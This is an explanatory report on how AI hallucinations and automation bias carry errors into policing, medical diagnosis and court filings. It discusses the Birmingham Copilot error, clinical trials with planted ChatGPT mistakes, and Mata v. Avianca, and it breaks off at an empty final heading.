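# How errors in AI systems affect institutions, public debate and human judgement

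## How a machine's error becomes a human or institutional error

People now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help draft court orders, read medical scans, score benefit claims and follow the news. These systems are usually right, but all of them make mistakes. Many are large language models (LLMs), which engineers train on large amounts of text to produce text in answer to a prompt. Chatbots such as Microsoft Copilot run on LLMs. The best-known LLM mistake is the hallucination, which is fluent output that presents something false or invented as fact, such as a court case that does not exist.

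An AI system's error causes harm only through what people do with it, usually in four steps: the system produces the error, a person accepts it, an institution acts on what that person passed on, and correction comes late or not at all. An institution here means a set of rules, roles and procedures that people accept as authoritative, such as a court, a hospital or a benefits office. Most institutions that use AI promise human oversight, meaning that a person can check, correct or overrule a system's output before it takes effect. Whether an error goes any further depends a good deal on how well that person checks.

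### An invented football match

On 16 October 2025, after hearing from West Midlands Police, Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group advised that the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should get no tickets for its supporters for a match at Aston Villa on 6 November. The group is a council body that advises on safety at sports grounds. After public criticism, its chair asked the police to set out their evidence in writing for another meeting on 24 October. In that report the police stated that Maccabi had last played in Britain on 9 November 2023, against West Ham United, but no such match took place. Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, discussed the error in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, a letter to the Home Secretary. He reported that, according to one police interviewee, someone had run a search with Microsoft Copilot and the match was "an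 AI hallucination".

The force had a dedicated intelligence structure for validating such material, which might have caught the mistake, but some of the report's contents never went through it. The commander responsible for intelligence did not help prepare the report, yet the most senior level of the force still approved it. The advisory group's chair intended to rely on the report for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue", and one officer told the inspectors that the force also drew its main media messages from it.

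The chief constable first told Members of Parliament (MPs) that the force had not used AI and that the error came from a Google search. On 14 January 2026, ten weeks after the match, he admitted in a letter that it came from Copilot, according to Al-Monitor's *UK police admit mistakes over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026). The Independent Office for Police Conduct (2026) announced a misconduct investigation five days later.

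The invented match entered the record eight days after the group had first decided, so it did not cause the ban. But AI may have contributed more than that one fixture. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) reports confidential evidence that some of the key police claims about disorder in Amsterdam, where Maccabi had played a year earlier, also began with a Copilot query. Senior officers then repeated those claims to the advisory group and to the committee. Cooke mainly blamed confirmation bias, saying that officers expected trouble from these supporters and too readily accepted whatever fitted that expectation. Some of the errors he listed may not have involved AI. The police report gave the number of officers deployed in the Netherlands as 5,000, but the Dutch commanders told his inspectors that they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 only in connection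 with a match in Paris. The chatbot's invented match and this number, which was probably misheard, reached the same page because nobody checked them.

### Automation bias

Psychologists have studied automation bias for decades. It is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than the evidence for it warrants, and it leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on wrong advice from a machine, as happened with the West Ham fixture. A pharmacist makes one by refusing to dispense a safe pair of drugs because the software flagged an interaction that does not exist. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no warning, as when the pharmacist dispenses a dangerous pair that the software missed.

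Concern about overreliance on automation comes from aviation. In *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, a report on automated cockpits, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues traced it to 1981, when Wiener linked such overreliance to "complacency" among pilots. Others feared that pilots would lose track of what the aircraft's systems were doing and would struggle to take back manual control. Later in the 1990s, in *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley introduced terms the field still uses. They defined misuse as overreliance on automation, which leads people to monitor badly or make biased decisions, and disuse as the neglect of automation that would have helped.

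For a long time researchers studied complacency (lax monitoring of a machine that seems to work well) and automation bias (deference to its advice) separately. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reviewed the experiments on both and explained both in terms of attention. Complacency appears when an operator has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, distinguished the two by how the machine fails. Wrong advice triggers automation bias, and a failure to give advice exposes complacency.

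Research on the subject shifted to medicine as diagnostic software spread. In *Automation complacency*, Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) describe complacency as partly a learned carelessness, to which experts are no less prone than beginners. They cite a 2023 randomised crossover study in which AI made clinicians faster and more accurate overall, but nearly half of the errors they made with its help were associated with the AI misleading them. In interviews, all the clinicians denied that it had misled them. If this is typical, asking people whether they rely too much on a machine is of little use, and researchers have to infer it from their behaviour.

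### Measuring reliance

The 2026 paper *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues) separates trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which an observer can count. To count it, the observer must know whether the advice in each case was right and whether the person followed it. Overreliance means following the system when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. As an invented example, suppose that a system advises on 100 yes-or-no cases and gets 90 of them right, and that a reviewer looks at every case.

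| | Reviewer follows the advice | Reviewer rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right (90 cases) | 85 correct decisions | 5 right answers spoiled (underreliance) |
| Advice wrong (10 cases) | 5 errors let through (overreliance) | 5 errors caught |

The reviewer has corrected five of the system's ten errors but has also overturned five of its 90 correct decisions. The number of correct decisions is therefore 85 + 5 = 90, the same as it would have been without the reviewer. Ten people still receive a wrong decision, but five of them would have received a correct one from the system, and the mistake in their cases is the reviewer's.

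Reviewers need better judgement to improve on a good system than on a poor one, because a good system leaves fewer errors to catch and more right answers to overturn by mistake. When a system gets 90 answers in 100 right, a reviewer who catches half of the wrong ones improves accuracy only by overturning fewer than 5 of the 90 right ones, or about 5.6 per cent. If the system improves to 96 right answers in 100, catching half of the errors corrects only two answers, so the reviewer can overturn at most one of the 96 right answers and still improve accuracy.

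Reviewers need trust calibration, which means matching how far they rely on a system to how reliable it is on the case at hand. An average accuracy figure helps only a little, because it does not show whether the system is wrong about this particular case. Calibration is harder when the system searches for something rare, such as fraud or lying. A person who receives a flag needs to know the positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct. This depends on the false positive rate (the share of innocent or true items that the system wrongly flags) and on the base rate (the share of all checked items that really are fraudulent, false or whatever the system is looking for).

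The four cells show whether a person ended up agreeing with the machine, but not whether the machine influenced the decision. A doctor who reads an X-ray correctly and then sees correct advice would have been right anyway. Campagner and colleagues address this by recording the person's first judgement before the advice appears. The first judgement, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight possible patterns. In one of them, the person starts out right, receives wrong advice and switches to the wrong answer. This is automation bias in the strict sense, and the team compares how often it occurs with how often people in the same position kept their original answer. In the opposite pattern, which they call self-anchoring, a person starts out wrong, receives right advice and ignores it.

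They applied these measures to four experiments in which clinicians diagnosed real past cases, mostly with a simulated AI. The paper's introduction gives a total of 330 practitioners, but the four samples described add up to 314, of whom 274 took part in the endoscopy study. The influence index in the table below is the rise in agreement with the AI between first and final judgement, corrected for chance. The last column, which is not in the paper, is calculated from its figures as the rate of agreement times the share of agreements that were wrong, divided by the AI's error rate.

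| Task | Clinicians | AI accuracy | Final agreement with AI | Influence index | Wrong advice that stood in the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 274 | 80% | 81% | 0.13 | about 45% |
| Spine X-rays | 7 | 78% | 72% | 0.27 | about 13% |
| Electrocardiograms (ECGs) | 21 | 70% | 79% | 0.18 | about 71% |
| Knee MRI scans | 12 | 80% | 71% | 0.00 | about 32% |

The X-ray and MRI readers agreed with the AI about equally often, yet the advice moved the X-ray readers more than any other group and hardly moved the MRI readers at all. Anyone who counted only agreement would have judged the two groups alike. The radiologists who read the MRI scans erred towards underreliance. Their odds of clinging to a wrong first answer were about seven times their odds of accepting a correct one from the machine. (The X-ray result rests on seven orthopaedists and twelve images, so it should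 carry little weight on its own.)

The ECG readers' final decisions agreed with the machine's wrong advice more than two thirds of the time, but few of the readers had switched from a right answer because of it. Unaided, they were right only 56 per cent of the time, and in most of these cases they had already made a mistake before they saw the advice. A check by a second party is of little use when both parties make mistakes on the same cases.

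The paper's measure of appropriate influence is open to doubt. Its value across all four studies is −0.05, which taken literally means that clinicians relied on the AI slightly less sensibly than chance would predict. But when a clinician and the AI are both right from the start, the measure counts a success only if the clinician's confidence then rises, so a radiologist who was already certain and stayed certain counts as a failure. The simpler measure compares the odds of a correct decision with and without the AI. Those odds were higher with the AI in all four tasks, by a factor of 2 for the X-rays and a negligible 1.06 for the MRI scans.

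### When errors become rare

It seems obvious that a more accurate system will leave fewer mistakes for the institution to act on. That holds only if people go on checking as well as before. The number that gets past a reviewer is

uncaught errors = cases × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

where the detection rate is the share of the system's errors that the reviewer notices. Take 1,000 cases, again with invented numbers. A system that is wrong 10 per cent of the time makes 100 errors, and a wary reviewer who detects 80 per cent of them lets 20 through. A better system is wrong 4 per cent of the time and makes 40 errors. If the reviewer has grown used to good output and now detects only 40 per cent, 24 get through. The system has improved by more than half and the institution acts on more errors than it did before. The balance tips at a detection rate of 50 per cent, where the better system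 also leaves 20.

The research gives better evidence that vigilance falls when errors are rare than of how much it falls. Parasuraman and Riley list the reliability and consistency of automation, along with workload, among the factors that affect how well people monitor it. Wickens and colleagues built their experiment around the first failure after a run of correct operation, which is the situation a reviewer of a very good system faces. Janhonen and colleagues offer an explanation other than laziness, which is that people avoid mental effort where they can, and a shortcut that gives the right answer most of the time is usually worth taking. Reviewers who keep finding that outputs are correct come to see checking as not worth the effort.

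Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency arises when people have competing tasks, which are more common in some jobs than others. Detection may fall much less for a reviewer with time and only one thing to check than for the hypothetical reviewer. Parasuraman and Riley also warn that the factors interact, and that people differ so much that their use of automation is hard to predict. The fall in detection from 80 to 40 per cent is therefore an assumption, and a rather steep one. The clinical experiments cannot test it, because their AI systems were all of similar accuracy and the tasks differed. If anything, they show the opposite pattern, since the ECG readers had the least accurate AI and followed wrong advice most often, though their weak unaided performance is the likelier cause. The detection rate depends on both a reviewer's skill and alertness, which an institution cannot learn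 from its system's accuracy alone.

The errors that remain in a better system may also be harder to notice. Engineers tend to remove the crude ones first, and readers are more likely to question an absurd answer than a wrong but plausible one, such as an incorrect date and opponent for a football match.

### From one desk to every office

When an error passes from a person to an institution, it appears to have a different author. The members of the Birmingham group had a police report in front of them, not a chatbot's answer. They had reason to treat it as a police report, because their chair had asked for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". Institutions work because people at lower levels or in neighbouring bodies do not reopen every question that someone with the proper role has already settled. People are therefore less likely to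 challenge a false statement once it has passed the one point where somebody ought to check it.

Human oversight can also be nominal. Janhonen and colleagues distinguish decision support, in which a clinician weighs a recommendation, from decision substitution, in which the recommendation in effect becomes the decision. A vendor may sell a product as support while busy clinicians use it as a substitute. They argue that if nobody could assess the grounds for a recommendation in the time available, the clinician's approval adds nothing, and it becomes unclear who answers for the result. Sometimes the clinician lacks a fact that isn't in the record. A discharge program may classify a patient as fit to go home and have physical therapy there, without data on the flights of stairs between the street and the bedroom.

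Errors are also harder to catch when many officials use the same system. If a hundred caseworkers each misread the rules now and then, their mistakes will be scattered across different rules and days. A claimant who appeals will probably meet someone who does not share the misreading, and colleagues may notice that one office's decisions are unusual. If all hundred use one system that misreads a rule, every claimant to whom the rule applies gets the same wrong answer. These answers look sound because they agree with one another, and an official who consults the same system on appeal will get the same answer again. Researchers use the term "correlated errors" for mistakes that several systems or users make on the same items.

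Institutions turned errors into accepted practice long before they had computers. Janhonen and colleagues describe how anatomists determined the normal size of an infant's thymus, a gland in the chest, from the bodies of dead infants. These infants came from poor families, and disease and malnutrition had shrunk their glands. By that standard, a healthy thymus looked enlarged. Doctors came to believe that it blocked the airway and caused sudden infant death, and they treated thousands of patients with radiation, which greatly raised their risk of thyroid and breast cancer. A second opinion would not have protected a patient if the second doctor had learned the same anatomy.

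One advantage of a shared system over a hundred caseworkers is that its owner can fix a fault for every office at once. The fix applies only to new cases, and decisions the institution has already made stay in force until somebody finds and reopens them.

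## Doctors who receive wrong advice from a language model

Until recently, research on automation bias in medicine dealt mainly with software that reads scans and heart traces. An LLM writes out a diagnosis and the reasons for it in fluent, confident prose. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, suggests that this fluency could plausibly make doctors more likely to accept a mistake, though none of the studies it identified had tested this directly. A trial in Pakistan does show what happened when a chatbot gave doctors wrong advice.

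### The Lahore trial

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a team led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi at the Lahore University of Management Sciences gave doctors advice from ChatGPT and planted errors in some of it. Between 20 June and 15 August 2025, 44 physicians from several medical institutions each had 75 minutes to diagnose six short written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

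The team randomly assigned the physicians to two groups of 22. The control group could read ChatGPT-4o's recommendations for the six cases. The other group could read the same kind of recommendations, but with deliberate errors in three. Reading the advice was optional, and both groups could use ordinary medical references. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

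For each case, participants listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Three physicians then marked each answer without knowing which group it came from. Choosing the best diagnosis as the most likely earned 18 points, choosing a reasonable alternative earned 9, and most other items earned 1.

| | Sound advice in all six cases | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
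|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The confidence interval is, roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data. Even its mild end is a loss of 8 points.

The average probably understates the damage that a wrong recommendation did, because half of the second group's cases came with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those three cases, the gap on the other three must have been about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some never saw the errors. If the errors hurt only those who consulted it, their scores fell by about 40 points on each case with wrong advice. These estimates would be too high if doctors who noticed an error then distrusted sound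 advice in the next case, because part of the gap would come from good recommendations that went unused.

The headline figure also depends on the marking scheme, which the team changed. The team first registered the trial in April 2025, and that entry, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave the top diagnosis at most 2 points. The entry that MedPath copied while the trial was still listed as recruiting gave it up to 18, so the team does not seem to have chosen the new scheme after seeing the final results. If each of the three diagnoses could earn credit once for supporting findings and once for opposing ones, the top diagnosis makes up 18 of 30 points in the later scheme and only 2 of 23 in the earlier one. On the same assumption, the group averages imply that scores for everything except the top diagnosis fell by about 7 points, half as much as scores for the top diagnosis. Wrong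 advice would have lowered scores under either scheme, but the later one makes the fall look bigger.

The trial included only 44 physicians from one country, though the effect was large enough to show clearly. For a hospital deciding whether to allow chatbots, a more serious limit is that every participant had access to ChatGPT. The trial compares sound advice with partly wrong advice, so it cannot show whether a partly wrong chatbot is worse than none. Other research suggests that wrong advice is worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations made participants significantly less accurate than working unaided.

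The error rate in Lahore was also artificial. The physicians had no particular reason to expect mistakes in half of the cases, and some of the trust that lowered their scores would have helped them with the unaltered system.

### Wrong information or a bias towards machines

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to the name the Lahore team gave its result. They argue that the result shows the ordinary effect of wrong information from any source, not a bias towards machines. A doctor who reads a mistaken note from a colleague or paragraph in a reference book may also reach the wrong diagnosis. The Lahore team varied whether the advice was right but always presented it as ChatGPT's, so the study cannot separate the effect of wrong advice from the effect of its coming from a machine.

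To separate the two explanations, researchers would need another group of doctors who read the same wrong text under a different name, such as a senior colleague's. They would also need a group that reads the right text under the colleague's name, in case doctors pay more attention to one source than to the other. Suppose that wrong advice lowers doctors' scores by 14 points when they believe it comes from ChatGPT. If it also lowers them by 14 points under the colleague's name, the objection is correct. If it lowers them by only 6, the belief that a machine wrote the advice accounts for the other 8. If it lowers them by more than 14, doctors are biased towards people.

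Neither of the two Lahore trials had such a group, nor did the experiments with X-rays and mammograms described below. Some indirect evidence supports the objection. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease?*, a review, summarises research in which physicians were more likely to accept a correct suggested diagnosis than to reject an incorrect one. People with this tendency will make mistakes whether a person or a machine supplies the suggestion.

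The objection is right about what the trial can prove, but a misdiagnosed patient is no better off if the doctor would have believed a colleague too. The remedy does depend on why doctors accept wrong advice. Warnings about AI should help if doctors trust machines in particular too much. If they check all second-hand information too little, such warnings address only part of the problem, and a hospital would do better to train its doctors to form and defend their own diagnoses.

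### A traffic light beside the advice

The 20 hours of training had not fully protected the Lahore physicians from ChatGPT's errors, and the team next tried changing what doctors see when they read its advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of a nudge, a small change in how people see their options that steers them without taking any option away. Seventy-two physicians with AI training evaluated six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. This time both groups received the same mixture of right and wrong advice, and only one group saw the nudge.

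According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the registration, the nudge had two parts. The top of the panel showed the physician how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical datasets, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. Below that, a coloured signal indicated how confident other checks were in the recommendation for that case. The researchers had asked three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and GPT-5.1) to rate their confidence in it and averaged the ratings. The signal was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was at or above that level but below 100 per cent, and green if it was 100 per cent.

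Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is reasonable evidence that the nudge helped, but the benefit could be anything from trivial to about as large as the harm in the first trial. Because the physicians saw the general reminder and the coloured signal together, it is also unclear whether the reminder helped at all or the whole benefit came from the signal.

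A nudge of this kind might also make doctors reject good advice, and the average over six cases cannot rule that out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it raised scores by 20 points in the three cases with wrong advice and lowered them by 5 in the three with right advice. The average gain would be 7.5 points, almost exactly what the team found. In a clinic where only one recommendation in ten is wrong, the same nudge would lower the average by 2.5 points, because doctors would gain 20 points in one case and lose 5 in each of the other nine. The nudge would raise the average only if more than one recommendation in five were wrong. One of the study's registered secondary aims is to compare the nudge's effect across signal colours, which would help to show whether doctors had discounted sound advice.

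The thresholds are somewhat worrying because a correct recommendation gets a green label only if all three models are completely confident in it. Orange, which the designers meant as a call for continued vigilance, may therefore appear on a good deal of correct advice. Doctors might respond by checking everything a little more, or they might learn to ignore orange.

The colours also depend on the three models recognising a mistake. In the trial, researchers had inserted the mistakes, and GPT-5.1 had a fair chance of spotting an error that it would not have made itself. When the model produces an error unaided, GPT-5.1 may well make it too, and so may the other two if they learned from similar text. Such correlated errors could put a green light beside wrong advice. The trial is therefore better evidence of how doctors respond to a good warning than of how often such a system would give one.

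### What doctors gain from a chatbot

Doctors may also fail to benefit from a chatbot's correct advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared two groups of 25 US-licensed physicians. One group could use GPT-4 along with its usual references, and the other had only the references. Each physician had an hour for up to six vignettes based on real patients. The median scores per case were 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the trial gives no good evidence that access to the chatbot helped.

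GPT-4 alone scored a median of 92 per cent on the same cases. On average, it scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, although the confidence interval ran from 2 to 30 because the researchers ran the model only three times. Doctors with access to GPT-4 gained almost nothing from it, possibly because they relied on it too little. But Goh and colleagues had refined their own prompt over several attempts, and they suggest that the model's sensitivity to wording may explain the gap. Fourteen of the 50 physicians had used an LLM once or never, and some may have received poor answers to poor questions rather than rejecting good advice.

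*From tool to teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial in which doctors did little of the prompting themselves. The trial used the same vignettes and a customised GPT-4. The clinician and the system each analysed the case, and the system then listed where they agreed and disagreed and commented on every diagnosis. Of the 70 clinicians, 27 saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and 43 answered first. Clinicians averaged 85 per cent when they saw the AI's analysis first and 82 per cent when they answered first, compared with 75 per cent using conventional resources alone. The AI alone averaged 87 per cent.

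The 75 per cent comes from the first answers of the 43 clinicians who had not yet seen the AI's view. Their 6.8-point gain compares their own answers before and after they saw it, so a second look at the case might have produced some of the gain. The 9.9-point gain of the clinicians who saw the AI's view first does not have this problem, because it compares different people whom the researchers had assigned at random. Everett and colleagues credit the structured workflow for their doctors doing better than those in the earlier Goh trial, but practice with AI may have helped. Thirty-nine per cent of their clinicians used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 16 per cent of the physicians in the Goh trial.

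Consulting the AI sometimes made clinicians' answers worse, even though nobody had planted errors in its advice. Among clinicians who answered before consulting it, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, nearly always by a single point.

These gains and the Lahore losses can both be real. Suppose that right advice raises a doctor's score by 10 points and wrong advice lowers it by 18, a gap of 28 points. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, the doctor gains 7.2 points on average. If half are wrong, as in Lahore, the doctor loses 4 points on average. In the first case, a hospital that looked only at the average would see a success, even though the doctor did worse with the chatbot than without it for one patient in ten.

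Whether doctors should see an AI's advice before or after giving their own answer depends on how good the advice is. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, the researcher Xu reports that people deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it first, and that LLM explanations had this effect on physicians too. Such deference lowers scores when the advice is bad, but good advice can make it helpful. In the Everett trial, clinicians who saw the AI first scored about 9 per cent better on final diagnoses and next steps than those who answered first, probably because the AI was usually right.

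Answering first has another drawback when the doctor's answer goes into the prompt, because the AI may repeat it. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases after the trial. When the clinician had gone first, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48 per cent of cases. When the AI had gone first, the two lists overlapped completely in only 3 per cent. A doctor who asks for a second opinion in this way may feel reassured by agreement that isn't independent.

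### Scans, explanations and missed cancers

In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) screened 5,850 articles and reviewed 45 studies to find out why AI advice helps in some settings and harms in others. Experienced clinicians may gain less from AI than inexperienced ones, though the studies disagreed. Systems that give reasons for their suggestions can increase clinicians' trust, but clinicians may then trust wrong suggestions too, which can make the clinician and AI together perform worse. Jackson and colleagues conclude that researchers should study "appropriate trust", which is much the same as trust calibration, instead of simply trying to raise trust.

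Their warning about explanations matters because regulators have encouraged developers to supply them as a safeguard. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a study in which Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and her colleagues tested that safeguard. Several hundred clinicians in 13 US states read vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Unaided, they were right 73 per cent of the time. The researchers then showed them predictions from an ordinary model or from a systematically biased one, with or without image-based explanations.

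| Model | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Systematically biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy by about 11 points, several times as much as the standard model raised it. Explanations recovered about 2 of those points, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Two thirds of the participants had not known that an AI model could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, so many of them would not have known what to look for. Unlike scattered mistakes, such a bias can affect the same kind of patient every time, and a hospital will keep repeating the error if its doctors cannot detect it.

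Experience offers some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites figures from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent, so even they misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. Their smaller drop fits the finding that experts may gain less from AI, since people who rely on their own judgement lose less from bad advice and benefit less from good advice.

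Dratsch's radiologists made commission errors, meaning that they followed a wrong suggestion. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) covers omission errors as well. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI while a device tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial AI system that marks suspicious regions and gives each a score. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 cancer-free cases that it wrongly flagged.

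When the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71 to 39 per cent. Their eyes also settled on points in the image slightly less often, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. The readers seem to have taken the absence of a mark as a sign that there was no cancer, and searched a little less actively. Their gaze changed much less than their sensitivity, so they may mainly have given less weight to what they saw, rather than failed to look at it.

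When the AI falsely marked something as suspicious, readers correctly cleared 39 per cent of cases, compared with 21 per cent of the same cases without AI. Automation bias does not predict this improvement. A low suspicion score may have reassured the readers. Or they may have become less inclined to call anything cancer by the second round, which would explain why they both missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women. The study had no group that read the images twice without AI, so it could not test whether this happened. The fall in sensitivity is large enough to take seriously, but the AI may not account for all of it.

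### From test cases to patients

All these figures are scores for answers about written cases or old images, and no patient's treatment depended on those answers. The 2026 study *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* came somewhat closer to practice by giving doctors spoken AI support during a simulated consultation. According to the paper, most randomised trials of LLM support have used static text or structured tasks. But a simulated consultation still cannot show whether a patient's symptoms later get worse.

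The harm in ordinary care could be smaller than in the Lahore trial. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis usually orders tests, and the results may contradict it. Colleagues, pharmacists and the patient may object before any treatment starts. A chatbot in normal use should also be wrong less often than one to which researchers have added errors.

There are also reasons to expect a larger effect in practice. The Lahore physicians had more than 12 minutes per case, all the relevant facts on the page and no patients waiting. In an editorial on Jabbour's study, Rohan Khera of Yale University and his co-authors expected time pressure to worsen errors from automation bias. People also defer more when an output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. On a ward, checking a diagnosis may require another scan or a specialist.

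Doctors also cannot count on the results of treatment to reveal the mistake. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) reports two experiments by Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues, in which an AI wrongly divided patients with a fictitious disease into those who were highly sensitive to a treatment and those who were not. Doctors could see how the patients fared. In one experiment, the treatment worked moderately well in both groups, but doctors judged it highly effective in the patients the AI had called sensitive. In the other, patients recovered equally often without the treatment, and doctors made the same mistake. Viñas attributes this partly to causal illusion, the belief that one event causes another when the two are unconnected. That would also fit the objection of Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, since people can have this illusion without using AI.

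Evidence that wrong advice has affected treatment comes from an older kind of software. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of ECGs in which software wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10 per cent this led to unnecessary drugs to control the heart's rhythm and prevent clots. Drugs that prevent clots also make bleeding more likely.

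## Invented case law in court filings and in judges' orders

Since 2023, lawyers, people representing themselves and at least one judge have relied on court decisions that AI systems invented. Hallucinations should be easier to catch in court than almost anywhere else, because a lawyer who doubts a citation can usually look it up in minutes. American lawyers support their arguments with precedents, which are earlier court decisions on similar questions, and a citation gives the volume and page where anyone can find the decision.

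### Mata v. Avianca

In 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because he had brought it too late. Mata's lawyers replied on 1 March 2023 with a document that relied on decisions ChatGPT had invented. According to Judge Castel's ruling in *Mata v. Avianca*, Steven Schwartz did the research but was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document. LoDuca read it for style and looked up none of the cases, because he trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years.

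Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the decisions. Castel could not find several of them either, and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. Schwartz had searched for one, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, without success, but automation bias led him to blame the search. He testified that he thought the cases might be unpublished or hard to get, and that it never occurred to him that ChatGPT could make one up.

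The lawyers then filed text that ChatGPT had also written, presenting it as excerpts from the decisions. The *Varghese* text begins as a claim over the death of George Varghese and turns into a complaint by Anish Varghese that an airline refused to let him board an overbooked flight. It cites further decisions that do not exist. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly, and wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem promptly.

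### A count of decisions

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list called *AI Hallucination Cases* of rulings in which a judge found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. The list had 1,455 entries on 17 May 2026. The two earlier figures in the table below come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), and the latest comes from Vaquill AI (2026), which sells legal data and consulted the list on 12 October.

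| Date | Decisions listed | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The total has grown almost fifteenfold in 16 months, but the daily average, calculated here from the totals, did not rise between the last two periods. Charlotin adds decisions when he learns of them, so the pace also depends on how quickly he finds them or readers report them to him.

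People sometimes read these totals as a measure of how often AI gets the law wrong, but the list cannot provide one. The number of decisions on it depends on several quantities that nobody knows:

listed decisions = filings written with AI × share containing inventions × share that somebody catches × share that a judge writes about and Charlotin finds

Suppose lawyers file 100,000 AI-assisted documents in one year and 1 per cent contain an invented case, which makes 1,000 faulty filings. The next year they file 400,000 and 0.5 per cent are faulty, which makes 2,000. If people catch and report the same share of faulty filings in both years, the list of reported filings grows twice as fast in the second year, even though the error rate has halved.

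Better detection could also explain some of the growth. eDiscovery Today doubts this, because a more thorough search should also have turned up many more cases from 2023 and 2024, and it has not. That is a fair objection to the idea that Charlotin has merely become better at finding rulings. But judges and opposing lawyers may also have become more suspicious, and a judge who suspected nothing in 2023 would have written no ruling for Charlotin to find.

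The list also covers very different people and outcomes. By Vaquill AI's count, 885 of the list's 1,492 American entries involve people representing themselves and 587 involve lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in a little over nine months of 2026. Only 116 of the 587 record a professional sanction, and many entries record nothing worse than a warning. Nearly 80 per cent of the entries involving lawyers do not identify the AI tool.

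### Fourteen cases out of sixty

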